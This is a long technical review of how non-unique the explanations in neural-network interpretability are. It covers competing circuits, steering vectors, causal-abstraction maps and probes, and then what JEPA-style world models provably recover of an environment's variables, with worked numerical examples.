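These totals probably exaggerate the conflict. Two circuits count separately even if the only difference is one harmless connection. XOR also has only four input cases, apart from added noise, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to four gates. But a network trained on a more realistic task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

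### Many circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. A standard test is indirect object identification, in which the model reads about two people, one of whom gave something away, and must name the recipient. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a subgraph of GPT-2 that does this on its own, then searched for a second one with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both were right every time.

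This shows that either subgraph can do the task with the rest of the model switched off, but not that the intact model uses them as two separate mechanisms. With the first subgraph removed, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of the second subgraph's connections. Either the 96 shared connections are important or the other active parts interfere.

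Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a task that required copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They used groups of words that differed in how common they were. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. The same methods can detect a difference in mechanism, as they did in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

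*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found disagreements that are harder to dismiss as redundancy. The study applied 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings to GPT-2 on the indirect object identification task. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about the model. Pairs of these statements disagreed 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late ones. The circuits tended to be right about different examples, so they were not interchangeable.

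However, many of these circuits were poor explanations. The smallest were right only about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Disagreement among them is better evidence of unreliable methods than of rival explanations that fit equally well. Among circuits of the same size, disagreement fell to 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits.

### When a map can find any algorithm

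The algorithm strategy uses causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on both have matching effects. Since a network may not store each of the algorithm's variables in its own units, researchers first apply an alignment map, a one-to-one function that gives the hidden vectors new coordinates. They then intervene on those coordinates and map the result back.

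A passive change of coordinates changes what it means to alter one variable while keeping the others fixed. Raising h₁ by 1 while keeping h₂ fixed moves the hidden vector by (1, 0). If the coordinates are h₁ and h₁ + h₂ instead, raising the first by 1 while keeping the second fixed moves the vector by (1, −1). With readout weights (2, 3), the first change raises the output by 2 and the second lowers it by 1. Counting too many transformations as symmetries leaves too little to interpret, and allowing too many alignment maps lets researchers find whatever they look for.

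Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. They assume that

- the inputs are countable, as texts are,
- different inputs have different hidden vectors at every layer,
- some hidden vector at each layer produces each possible output, and
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

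When each hidden vector identifies its input, a flexible enough map can give any property of the input its own coordinate. It can also send each new combination of coordinates to a hidden vector that produces the output the algorithm requires. The match between the network and the algorithm then comes from the map and gives no information about the network.

Such maps can be learned. With nonlinear maps, an algorithm for indirect object identification reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model. But a nonlinear map had low accuracy when tested on names absent from its training data, apparently because it had memorised facts about the training names instead of finding a general mechanism.

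### Different steering vectors with similar effects

When researchers steer a language model towards more formal writing, they often say that the vector they add represents formality. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that the effect doesn't justify this claim, because infinitely many other vectors have the same effect.

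The argument uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each latent coordinate. A small step v in latent space changes the outputs by approximately Jv. The null space of J consists of the steps for which Jv = 0. In the two-coordinate network, J is the readout (2, 3), and its null space contains (3, −2), since 2·3 + 3·(−2) = 0. Steering with (1, 0) raises the output by 2. Subtracting (3, −2) from this vector gives (−2, 2), which also raises the output by 2, although the cosine between the two steering vectors is −0.71.

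Adding a null-space vector leaves the weights unchanged but puts the network in a different state, whereas a change of basis transforms both the representations and the readout. After the earlier shear, the two steering vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the readout becomes (2, 1). Both vectors still raise the output by 2, and they remain different from each other.

Even so, this example contains no rival mechanisms, because we can identify each steering vector by its effect, Jv, which is 2 for both. The vectors conflict only if someone claims that only one of them is the network's representation of formality.

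In a real model, J depends on the prompt. If J were (1, 1) for another prompt, adding (3, −2) would raise the output by 1. Two steering vectors are therefore equivalent only if their difference is in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat the null space as the same for all prompts in their proof, which also requires J to have fewer independent rows than the layer has coordinates. That requirement is not guaranteed to hold, because there are far more possible words than coordinates.

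One study tested whether different steering vectors can have similar effects, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and five traits, including formality and truthfulness. It made steering vectors from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, added random perpendicular vectors of length one, and used classifiers to score the resulting text. The average difference in scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which the study treats as negligible. Steering vectors from two different methods also had similar effects, though the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. But when the perpendicular test was repeated on prompts like those used to make the vectors, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

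The models' logits undermine the claim of equivalence. When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, adding it often changed the logits almost as much as steering did. For formality in Qwen, steering changed them by 43.7 and the extra vector changed them by another 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so replacing one with the other moves the representation about √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular vector does. If every direction mattered equally, adding the perpendicular vector would therefore change the logits about 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as the replacement. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's ratios, between 0.47 and 0.68, are better evidence that some directions matter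 less.

The researchers also estimated the null space from how the representations vary, not from J, and acknowledge that they didn't check whether the two agree. A direction in which representations rarely vary may still affect the output. The study is a reason to be cautious about saying that a steering vector represents a trait, because classifiers of finished text can't distinguish many of these vectors. It doesn't show that further evidence couldn't distinguish them.

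### Restricting the explanations

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear alignment maps. The architecture gives some reason for this, since later layers apply matrices to the residual stream and can pick out a linear direction in one step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that there was no known example of a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such representations. But researchers mostly search with linear maps, so it is unsurprising that they mostly find linear representations. Linearity is a reasonable working assumption for the residual stream but is less justified elsewhere.

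Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly and has an extra unit that records the gender of the subject but connects to nothing. Let n be the number coordinate, with "are" for positive values, and g the gender coordinate. A sentence about a man has n = −0.5 and g = −1, and one about a woman has n = −0.5 and g = 1. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is (n + g)/√2 and the other is (n − g)/√2 up to sign. Copying the first from the woman's sentence into the man's changes n to 0.5, and the model switches from "is" to "are". Gender seems to control the verb, though the gender unit has no effect on anything. (The model still chooses "is" for the unaltered sentence about the woman, so one should check ordinary runs too.)

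They also found such spurious features in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the maps therefore reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

Requiring an explanation to work on new cases is easier to justify than preferring the smallest circuit, because a mechanism should not depend on which examples a researcher chose. This requirement excludes the nonlinear map that failed on new names. There is no evident reason why a network would use as few parts as possible, and Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

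### Adding interventions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how a preference for small circuits can exclude the right answer. Suppose two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour when everything else is set to zero. The smallest circuits are therefore A alone and B alone, and there is no reason to prefer one over the other.

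If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. A and B are each sufficient, and the mistake was to infer that only one of them was part of the mechanism.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports similar redundancy in three small language models. The models answered questions that required two steps, such as finding the country of the Eiffel Tower and then that country's capital. In 28 of 32 cases, copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the first step made the model prefer that step's answer (France) to the final answer (Paris). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons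 in common could each change the preference.

A better intervention can also refute an explanation. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capitals. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons seemed to carry information about the answer, but replacing their values with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing had removed a constant signal that the model relied on, not information about a particular capital.

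Researchers have a good independent reason to add interventions, since a claim about a mechanism implies what will happen when someone changes its parts. But the choice of intervention matters. Setting neurons to zero may put them far outside their normal range, whereas substituting their values from other inputs uses values they actually take. In a large network, researchers also don't know in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

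### Stating the assumptions, or accepting several explanations

*The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs of people. The paper proposes treating interpretability as statistical inference. Researchers would state which questions an explanation must answer, which explanations they allow and how they measure errors. They would report all the explanations if several fit equally well. They would also run the same analysis on a network with random weights.

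Probes of BERT predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive, but not significantly better than probes of randomised versions of BERT. For Pythia-160M, a linear probe could predict the coordinates of places fairly well (an R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect) from the vectors that represent their names before the first layer. Probes of trained layers did only slightly better than probes of random ones, although the difference was clear by the last layers. A successful probe for location is therefore weak evidence that a model's layers have constructed a map.

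Stating assumptions does not justify them, and a researcher can still choose ones that favour a preferred explanation. But stating them lets others see the choice and test a different one.

Méloux and colleagues also consider accepting several explanations, as physicists accept the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions. This is reasonable if the explanations answer different questions, or if a network uses several mechanisms at once. But it doesn't resolve the conflicts they counted, because they deliberately kept the explanations' purpose the same. For some purposes, a conflict is itself a failure. Mahale's example is the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If one analyst attributes a decision mainly to a model's early layers and another mainly to the late ones, an auditor can't simply accept both.

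## What learning to predict the world fixes in a latent state

A world model learns from data that an environment produced. A video of a robot arm, for example, depends on the angles of the arm's joints, and the arm has these angles whether or not anyone trains a network on the video. Rival accounts of what a network represents are hard to exclude by studying the network alone. But if training on the video tied the latent coordinates to the joint angles, we could use the environment to help decide between those accounts.

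In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions fix it up to a known group of transformations. The question for world models is which assumptions make the environment's variables identifiable, and how large that group is.

### Why observations alone are not enough

Let the state z be the list of the environment's own variables, and let x = g(z) be an observation, such as a camera image. The function g is unknown and usually nonlinear. An encoder f turns x into a representation, so the representation of z is h(z) = f(g(z)).

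*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-variable example in which many descriptions fit the same observations. Adding the square of the second variable to the first turns the states (2, 1) and (2, 2) into (3, 1) and (6, 2). The first variable, which had the same value in both states, now has different values, but g still produces the same images if it first subtracts the square. This is a nonlinear version of replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹, and any smooth function can take the place of the square. The paper traces the general problem to work by Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen (1999) and by Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019).

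Knowing how the variables are distributed rules out some of these replacements, but not all of them. If both variables follow a bell curve, for instance, the first plus the square of the second does not, so that replacement is ruled out. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) tests a spiral map that is not ruled out. It rotates each point about the origin by 180 degrees times the point's distance from the origin, sending (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and (1.5, 0) to (0, −1.5). Every point stays at the same distance from the origin, so a round Gaussian cloud of points has the same distribution afterwards, although nearly every point has moved.

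### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Yann LeCun proposed joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, in 2022. A JEPA does not try to reproduce an image. Its encoder f represents two related observations, a context x_c and a target x_t, and a predictor p estimates the second representation from the first. Training reduces the squared error

‖p(f(x_c)) − f(x_t)‖².

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, show that this loss leaves the coordinates open when prediction is perfect. Multiply every representation by an invertible matrix A and replace the predictor by one that undoes A, applies p and then applies A again. The new prediction is

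A p(A⁻¹A f(x_c)) = A p(f(x_c)),

and the new target is A f(x_t). If the old error was zero, the new one is too. If it was some vector e, it becomes Ae, which has the same length when A is a rotation. But if A halves every coordinate, the loss falls to a quarter. Without a further constraint, training can therefore shrink all representations to a single point, a failure called collapse.

At zero loss, the freedom is much larger than the group of invertible matrices. The same algebra works with any invertible function, linear or not, in place of A, provided the predictor is flexible enough. Perfect prediction alone therefore doesn't rule out the spiral or the added square.

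### Recovery up to a rotation

LeJEPA, a training method that Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a standard Gaussian distribution, which has variance one in every direction and no correlations. The basic method pulls together the representations of two related views, such as nearby frames of a video, without using a predictor.

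Klindt and colleagues make three general assumptions about the world:

- Its N variables are independent and change independently of one another.
- They have the same distribution in both views.
- The new value of each variable is a function of its old value plus noise that doesn't depend on the old value.

For their main theorem, they also assume that the variables are standard Gaussian and that they change by the rule

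z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. If ρ = 0.9, the new value is 0.9 times the old one plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.44. The theorem concerns encoders with N coordinates whose representations are standard Gaussian. It states that the mean squared distance between the two views' representations is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it equals this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

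The proof starts from the fact that each latent coordinate has a fixed variance, so bringing the two views together is the same as raising the correlation between them. Given z, the average of z′ is ρz. Squaring the rule for z′ and averaging over the noise shows that the average of z′² − 1 is ρ²(z² − 1). The functions z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on are the Hermite polynomials, and the one of degree d has a correlation of ρᵈ between views. Different Hermite polynomials are uncorrelated, both within a view and across the two. The variance of any latent coordinate therefore splits into a linear share w₁, a quadratic share w₂ and so on, and its correlation between views is

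w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

Suppose that ρ = 0.9 and that a coordinate's variance is 80% linear and 20% quadratic. Its correlation is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.81 = 0.882, below the 0.9 of a linear coordinate. Any nonlinear share lowers the correlation, so at the minimum every coordinate is linear and h(z) = Qz for some matrix Q. The coordinates must also be uncorrelated and have variance one, which makes Q orthogonal. The spiral fails because it separates nearby states. For example, it moves (1, 0) and (1.5, 0), which are 0.5 apart, to points 1.8 apart.

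No amount of data of this kind can determine Q, because the Gaussian cloud and the rule for z′ are the same in every direction.

Real training only approaches the minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error. Let δ be the excess loss and ε the distance of the representations' covariance matrix from the identity. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some Q satisfies

average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

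In a world with a single variable, the coordinate above has a loss of 2 − 2 · 0.882 = 0.236, and the minimum is 0.2. So δ = 0.036 and D = 0.036/0.18 = 0.2, which equals the quadratic share of the variance. With ε = 0, the bound is 0.24, and the actual error is about 0.21. At ρ = 0.99, the same distortion would raise the loss by only 0.004, so a large distortion can accompany a small excess loss when two views are almost identical.

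### Why the variables have to be Gaussian

Klindt and colleagues prove a converse, that among worlds satisfying the three general assumptions, only those with Gaussian variables guarantee that the best representation is linear. The loss favours functions of the state that change slowly. If a variable with probability density p drifts under constant random noise, a linear function of it can be one of the slow functions the loss selects only if the slope of log p is linear. That makes log p a parabola and p Gaussian. For other distributions, the slowest function either always increases or always decreases with the variable, so it preserves the order of the variable's values but not their spacing.

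Gaussian variables are necessary but not sufficient, because the rule for how they change over time also matters. A world could flip the sign of every value between −1 and 1 before applying the rule above. Its variables would still be Gaussian, but the most predictable functions of them would be different.

The variables must also change at similar speeds. Suppose one has ρ = 0.99 and the other ρ = 0.9. The quadratic polynomial of the slow variable has a correlation of 0.99² ≈ 0.98 between views, which is higher than the fast variable's 0.9. If training constrains only the covariance, an encoder with two coordinates does best by representing the slow variable twice, once directly and once through its square, and omitting the fast one. Klindt and colleagues observed this in experiments. Avoiding it requires the square of the largest ρ to be below the smallest ρ.

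### Planning in rotated coordinates

A planner uses a world model to compare sequences of actions by their expected cost. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with h(z) = Qz gives the same best plan, at the same cost, as planning with z, provided that rotating the state never changes the cost.

The condition is needed because Q is unknown, so the planner applies the same cost formula directly to the learned coordinates. Suppose the goal is to bring the first variable to zero, and the cost is z₁². If Q swaps the two axes, the first latent coordinate is z₂, so the formula penalises the wrong variable. The squared distance to a goal state avoids this problem, because the encoder applies Q to both the goal and the current state, and Q preserves distances. A shear would not preserve distances, so it matters for planning that training restricts Q to a rotation rather than allowing any invertible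 matrix.

Klindt and colleagues also include cost functions whose weights an engineer sets directly in the learned coordinates. Strictly, these are not rotation-invariant. The planner finds the best plan for the cost function as written, but without knowing Q, nobody can tell which of the world's variables that function penalises.

### Tests inside and outside the assumptions

The theorem's prediction holds very closely in simulated Gaussian worlds. Klindt and colleagues scrambled between 2 and 4,096 variables with a nonlinear function and trained LeJEPA on the result. They measured recovery by R², the share of the true variables' variance that a linear readout explains. R² was above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for a linear readout of the scrambled observations. It fell to 0.66 with 4,096 variables, but training on batches of 1,024 examples instead of 256 raised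 it to 0.9994. The encoder's architecture matched the inverse of the scrambling function, so these runs test the training objective, not whether an ordinary network could learn the inverse.

Of the distribution shapes tested, recovery was best for Gaussian variables. LeJEPA tolerated other shapes better than a method that constrains only the covariance.

A more realistic test used images of a simulated arm described by a shoulder angle and a wrist angle. When Klindt and colleagues drew the angles from the Gaussian rule with ρ of 0.9 or more, R² was 0.95. They then used angles recorded while a trained controller moved the same arm. With consecutive frames, R² was 0.71 for the shoulder and −0.03 for the wrist, no better than guessing the wrist's average angle. With frames eight steps apart, the values rose to 0.80 and 0.78, but at 64 steps the shoulder fell to 0.55. The controller preferred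 certain wrist positions, and the two joints moved at different speeds. The arm and the rendering were the same in both conditions, so what the latent coordinates track depends on the data collection as well as the environment.

They tested planning by drawing a straight line between two representations and finding the image closest to each point on it. The encoder trained on Gaussian data produced paths about as short as straight lines between the true joint angles, while the encoder trained on recordings produced longer ones.

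The theorem assumes that the encoder has as many coordinates as the world has variables. In a world with eight variables, an encoder with four coordinates preserved a four-dimensional part of the state and lost the rest, with an R² of 0.49. Extra coordinates did little harm in that world, but in a two-variable world that used the spiral, they encoded nonlinear functions of the state.

The true variables behind natural photographs are not known, so Klindt and colleagues trained probes to predict labels for nine properties, such as pose, colour and background. LeJEPA's mean accuracy was 0.677, compared with 0.628 and 0.589 for two other methods trained on the same images. A network with random weights reached 0.545, and chance is 0.5. LeJEPA's modest lead in probe accuracy does not show that it recovered the variables behind the photographs.

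### What actions add

LeJEPA's theorem covers a world that changes by itself. A planner also has to know what its own actions do. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study a world with the rule

z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action, and a learner whose predictor receives both the representation and the action. They prove that the best encoder and predictor recover the state, A and B, all in coordinates that differ from the true ones by a single rotation. Besides Gaussian states, actions and noise, and representations constrained to be standard Gaussian, the proof requires two conditions. The first is a version of the requirement of similar speeds. The second is that the actions vary in every direction even when the state is the same.

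Their proof also shows that, in a linear Gaussian world with noise, a flexible predictor cannot compensate for a distorted encoder, because the distortion makes the next representation less predictable for any predictor. For the coordinate that is 20% quadratic, the predictable share of the variance falls from 0.81 to at most 0.78. Klindt and colleagues had no proof of this, but in tests with eight variables they found almost the same recovery with no predictor (0.989), a linear one (0.987) and a nonlinear one (0.988).

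The second condition matters because if a controller always responds to a state in the same way, the effect of its actions can't be separated from the effect of the state. Suppose the true rule is z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a plus noise, and the controller always chooses a = z. The data then show only that z′ is about 0.9z, and three models fit them equally well.

| Model | Prediction if a = z | Prediction if a = −z |
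|---|---|---|
| 0.5z + 0.4a (true) | 0.9z | 0.1z |
| 0.9z, action has no effect | 0.9z | 0.9z |
| 0.1z + 0.8a | 0.9z | −0.7z |

The data determine only a sum, just as they determined only the product of two weights in the hole argument for a network. Two networks with the same product always behave alike, but these three models make different predictions about what would happen if the controller acted differently. One such action would show which model is right, so the ambiguity comes from missing evidence rather than from having several descriptions of the same thing.

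A little variation in the actions identifies the rule in principle, but a model trained on such data can still make large errors when the actions vary more. Suppose the controller adds random noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1 to its usual action, and a model ignores the noise's effect. The model's squared error on the training data rises by 0.4² · 0.1² = 0.0016, less than 1% of the unavoidable error of about 0.19. For actions that depart from the usual ones with a standard deviation of 1, the error rises by 0.4² = 0.16, a hundred times as much. Zhang, Guan and colleagues prove that this factor can be 1/σ² in general. They construct a model with this error but do not claim that training would find it.

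In their simulations, models trained without variation in the actions predicted the controller's usual behaviour accurately but failed on other actions. With more variation, the models estimated A and B better, and plans ended closer to their goals. A low prediction error on recorded behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a world model has learned what actions do.

### From a rotation to individual variables

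If training fixes the state only up to a rotation, a latent coordinate can still mix a cup's position with a knife's, so the claim that a particular coordinate represents the cup needs further evidence.

Hua and colleagues use pairs of observations that share some variables and differ in others, for example the same scene under different lighting. They require one block of latent coordinates to agree within every pair. After training has removed all nonlinear distortions, any disagreement in this block must come from a linear mixture with the variables that changed. If the pairs together vary those variables in every direction, requiring agreement removes the mixture, and each block can then only rotate separately. But if viewpoint and lighting always change in the same proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and the method can't distinguish it from a shared variable.

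In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) recover each latent variable separately, up to order and sign. They do this by looking at which observed quantities, such as pixels, each variable affects, a set they call the variable's footprint. No statistic of the representations alone can do this, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged.

For example, let x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁² + z₂. There are three dependencies, since x₁ depends on z₁ and x₂ depends on both z₁ and z₂. After a 45-degree rotation of z₁ and z₂, both observed quantities depend on both new coordinates, so there are four dependencies. DSReg chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers the individual variables if an earlier method has recovered the state up to a rotation and two more assumptions hold.

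One condition is that no two variables have the same footprint, though one footprint may contain another, as in the example. The other condition is that effects do not cancel. If x₂ were z₁ + z₂, it would depend on only one of the coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. The rotated description would also have three dependencies, so counting dependencies could not distinguish it from the true one. The same problem can arise whenever an observed quantity is a weighted sum of two variables.

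The first assumption may be hard to meet in raw video. If an object can appear anywhere in the frame, its horizontal and vertical positions can each affect every pixel, so they have the same footprint. Footprints also depend on which quantities are observed. If each sensor recorded a different weighted sum of all the pixels, every variable would typically affect every sensor, even though the world and the information in the observations would be the same. The method identifies a variable by its relations to the chosen observations, somewhat as a dressed field describes one field relative to another.

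In practice, DSReg estimates the dependencies around a sample of data points and minimises the sum of their sizes rather than their number, because a count is harder to optimise. This can in principle select a different rotation from the one that minimising the number would. In synthetic worlds, DSReg recovered the variables almost perfectly, even when their footprints differed by a single observed quantity. When two variables had the same footprint, it found the plane they span but not the individual variables, as the theory predicts. For encoders trained on rendered images, it did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested it on a physical robot.

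### Agreement between separately trained models

If two encoders recover the same state as Q₁z and Q₂z, the rotation Q₂Q₁ᵀ turns the first representation into the second. *Social-JEPA* tests a looser version of this prediction. It trains pairs of JEPAs separately on different views of the same scenes, fits a matrix W from one model's representations to the other's, and measures R² on held-out pairs of observations.

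| Views | R² |
|---|---|
| Toy objects from directions 160 degrees apart | 0.891 |
| Front and rear cameras of a car | 0.852 |
| Front and side cameras of a car | 0.838 |
| Toy objects, patches of each image shuffled | 0.720 |
| Toy objects, pixels of each image shuffled | 0.616 |

This is much closer agreement than vision and language models show, but these pairs shared an architecture, a training objective and an environment. The matrix also converts a probe trained on one model into a probe for the other, by the same rule that changes W to WD⁻¹. When the researchers used W to guide a new model towards a trained one, the new model reached 85% accuracy with 28% of the computation.

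The results are weaker evidence about prediction in particular. For photographs from ImageNet, R² was 0.873 in one comparison and 0.489 in another. On the toy objects, a model that reconstructs missing parts of images reached 0.882, almost the same as the JEPA's score. MoCo v3, which learns by contrasting images, reached 0.987.

*Social-JEPA* attributes the linear relation to the freedom to multiply representations by A at zero loss. But nonlinear functions can also be applied at zero loss, so this freedom can't explain why a matrix fits so well. The theorem of Klindt and colleagues could explain the fit if its assumptions held, but these JEPAs prevented collapse differently from how the theorem assumes, and nobody checked whether the scenes' variables have the distribution it requires. Agreement between two models also doesn't show that either has recovered the state, because both could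 distort it in the same way.

### How much freedom remains

| Evidence and assumptions | What they fix | Remaining freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, with any invertible g | the state as a whole | any invertible function |
| Pairs of views, independent Gaussian variables, linear change at equal speeds | the state and how it changes | one rotation or reflection |
| The same, with pairs that share some variables | the shared and the changing block | a rotation or reflection within each block |
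| Actions that vary in every direction, linear Gaussian change at similar speeds | the state and the effects of actions | one rotation or reflection |
| A state known up to rotation, distinct footprints, no cancellation | each variable | order and sign |

So training can tie latent coordinates to an environment's variables, but the strong results come from worlds designed to meet the assumptions. Results can be much weaker in a more realistic environment. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel, which combines LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint with a predictor that receives actions, on data from a simulated robot that moves cubes. They then used probes to read the robot's state from the model's representations. The correlation between the probe's estimate and the true value was at least 0.93 for the gripper's opening, but at most 0.11 for the angle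 at which the gripper was turned, even with a nonlinear probe. When they also trained the encoder to report the robot's own sensor readings, the correlation for the angle rose to 0.98. Predicting the next representation had not been enough to make the angle accessible to the probes, although the images contained it.

The theory suggests possible causes, such as variables that change at different speeds, but the experiment doesn't show which of them are responsible. Klindt and colleagues argue that many important variables are sums of many small influences and so tend towards a Gaussian distribution. They admit that this is an argument, not evidence, and that observations alone can't establish whether the underlying variables are Gaussian.

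This also affects what "the world's own variables" means. An engineer can describe an arm by its joint angles or by the position of its hand, and can often calculate each description from the other. If one of them is Gaussian and changes linearly, a nonlinear alternative generally will not be, and LeJEPA will recover the first up to a rotation, whichever one the engineer had in mind. The theorem therefore supports claims about how a latent state relates to variables that are Gaussian and change linearly, but it gives no reason to think that these are the variables people have names for.

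## Which interpretability claims survive a change of coordinates

Researchers make claims about the inside of a network, such as that one unit encodes a property or that two features are nearly orthogonal. Some of these claims are true of every copy of the network that computes the same function, while others are true only of the copy studied. Researchers can use the network's symmetries to tell which claims are which.

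### A test for claims

The test has four steps.

1. Name the component that the claim is about, and decide what counts as behaviour, such as the output probabilities.
2. Find the exact group of changes to this component that leave the behaviour the same.
3. Apply a change from this group to the weights and to everything in the claim that belongs to the network, such as directions, subspaces and readouts. Leave the researcher's own rules as they are, such as "compute the cosine".
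4. Check whether the claim is still true.

If a permitted change can make a true claim false, the claim depends on the coordinates.

Suppose a layer before a linear readout has two latent coordinates, the first for an object's size and the second for its brightness. The readouts for size and brightness are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each property increases along the same direction as its readout. A shear that adds the second coordinate to the first changes the readouts to (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the directions to (1, 0) and (1, 1). A step along the new brightness direction raises brightness by 1 and changes size by 1 − 1 = 0, as before. A step along the old direction, (0, 1), would now also lower size by 1. A claim that a direction encodes brightness therefore survives if we transform the direction along with the readouts. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) gives the general rule that a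 readout a and a representation Z have the same product as Ta and T⁻ᵀZ for every invertible T.

The claim that the size and brightness directions are orthogonal does not survive, because their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. The table applies the test to six common types of claim.

| Claim | Does it survive? | Invariant restatement |
|---|---|---|
| "Unit 12 encodes X" | Yes in a ReLU layer, if the number changes when the units are reordered. No in an attention head's value space. | In a value space: "some readout gives X" |
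| "X is linearly decodable" | Yes, under any invertible matrix. | None needed |
| "Direction v encodes X" | Yes, if v and its readout change together. | "Adding v changes the readout of X by this amount" |
| "Features A and B are nearly orthogonal" | Yes where rotations and reflections are the only freedom. No before a linear readout or inside an attention head. | "Changing B hardly affects the readout of A" |
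| "This subspace carries X" | Yes for the whole subspace. No for particular axes within it or for the perpendicular projection onto it. | "Inputs that differ only in X differ only within this subspace" |
| "Removing this component changes the output" | Yes, if the rule for removing it changes with the weights. | "Replacing its value with its average changes the output" |

The last restatement uses an average because zero can depend on the coordinates too. Suppose a hidden value is 6, the next weight is 5 and the output is 30. A copy of the model can add 10 to every hidden value and subtract 50 at the readout, so it stores 16 and still outputs 5 · 16 − 50 = 30. Setting the hidden value to zero changes the output to 0 in the original and −50 in the copy. Replacing the hidden value with its average over many inputs has the same effect in both.

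### What passing the test does not establish

Some claims pass the test only because they are true of almost every network. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues require that a quantity be the same for all explanations the evidence can't distinguish, but differ between explanations it can distinguish. Linear decodability often fails the second requirement because, as in the earlier example of the ten cities, a linear probe can fit any labels when the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. Researchers therefore have to test probes on new inputs and compare them with simple baselines.

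A probe may also decode a property that plays no part in the task. Mazaheri gave a 27-billion-parameter model passages in various languages, followed by different questions. A single linear probe identified the passage's language 81% of the time when the question asked for it, and 58% of the time when the question was unrelated to it. With shuffled labels, the probe's accuracy was only 9%.

Near-orthogonality is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, the only changes of basis that preserve the function are rotations and reflections, which leave the angles between directions unchanged. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so measured angles still need to be compared with those between random directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports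 that the near-orthogonality of random directions weakened earlier findings that independent concepts are orthogonal, including findings based on the covariance-adjusted inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch.

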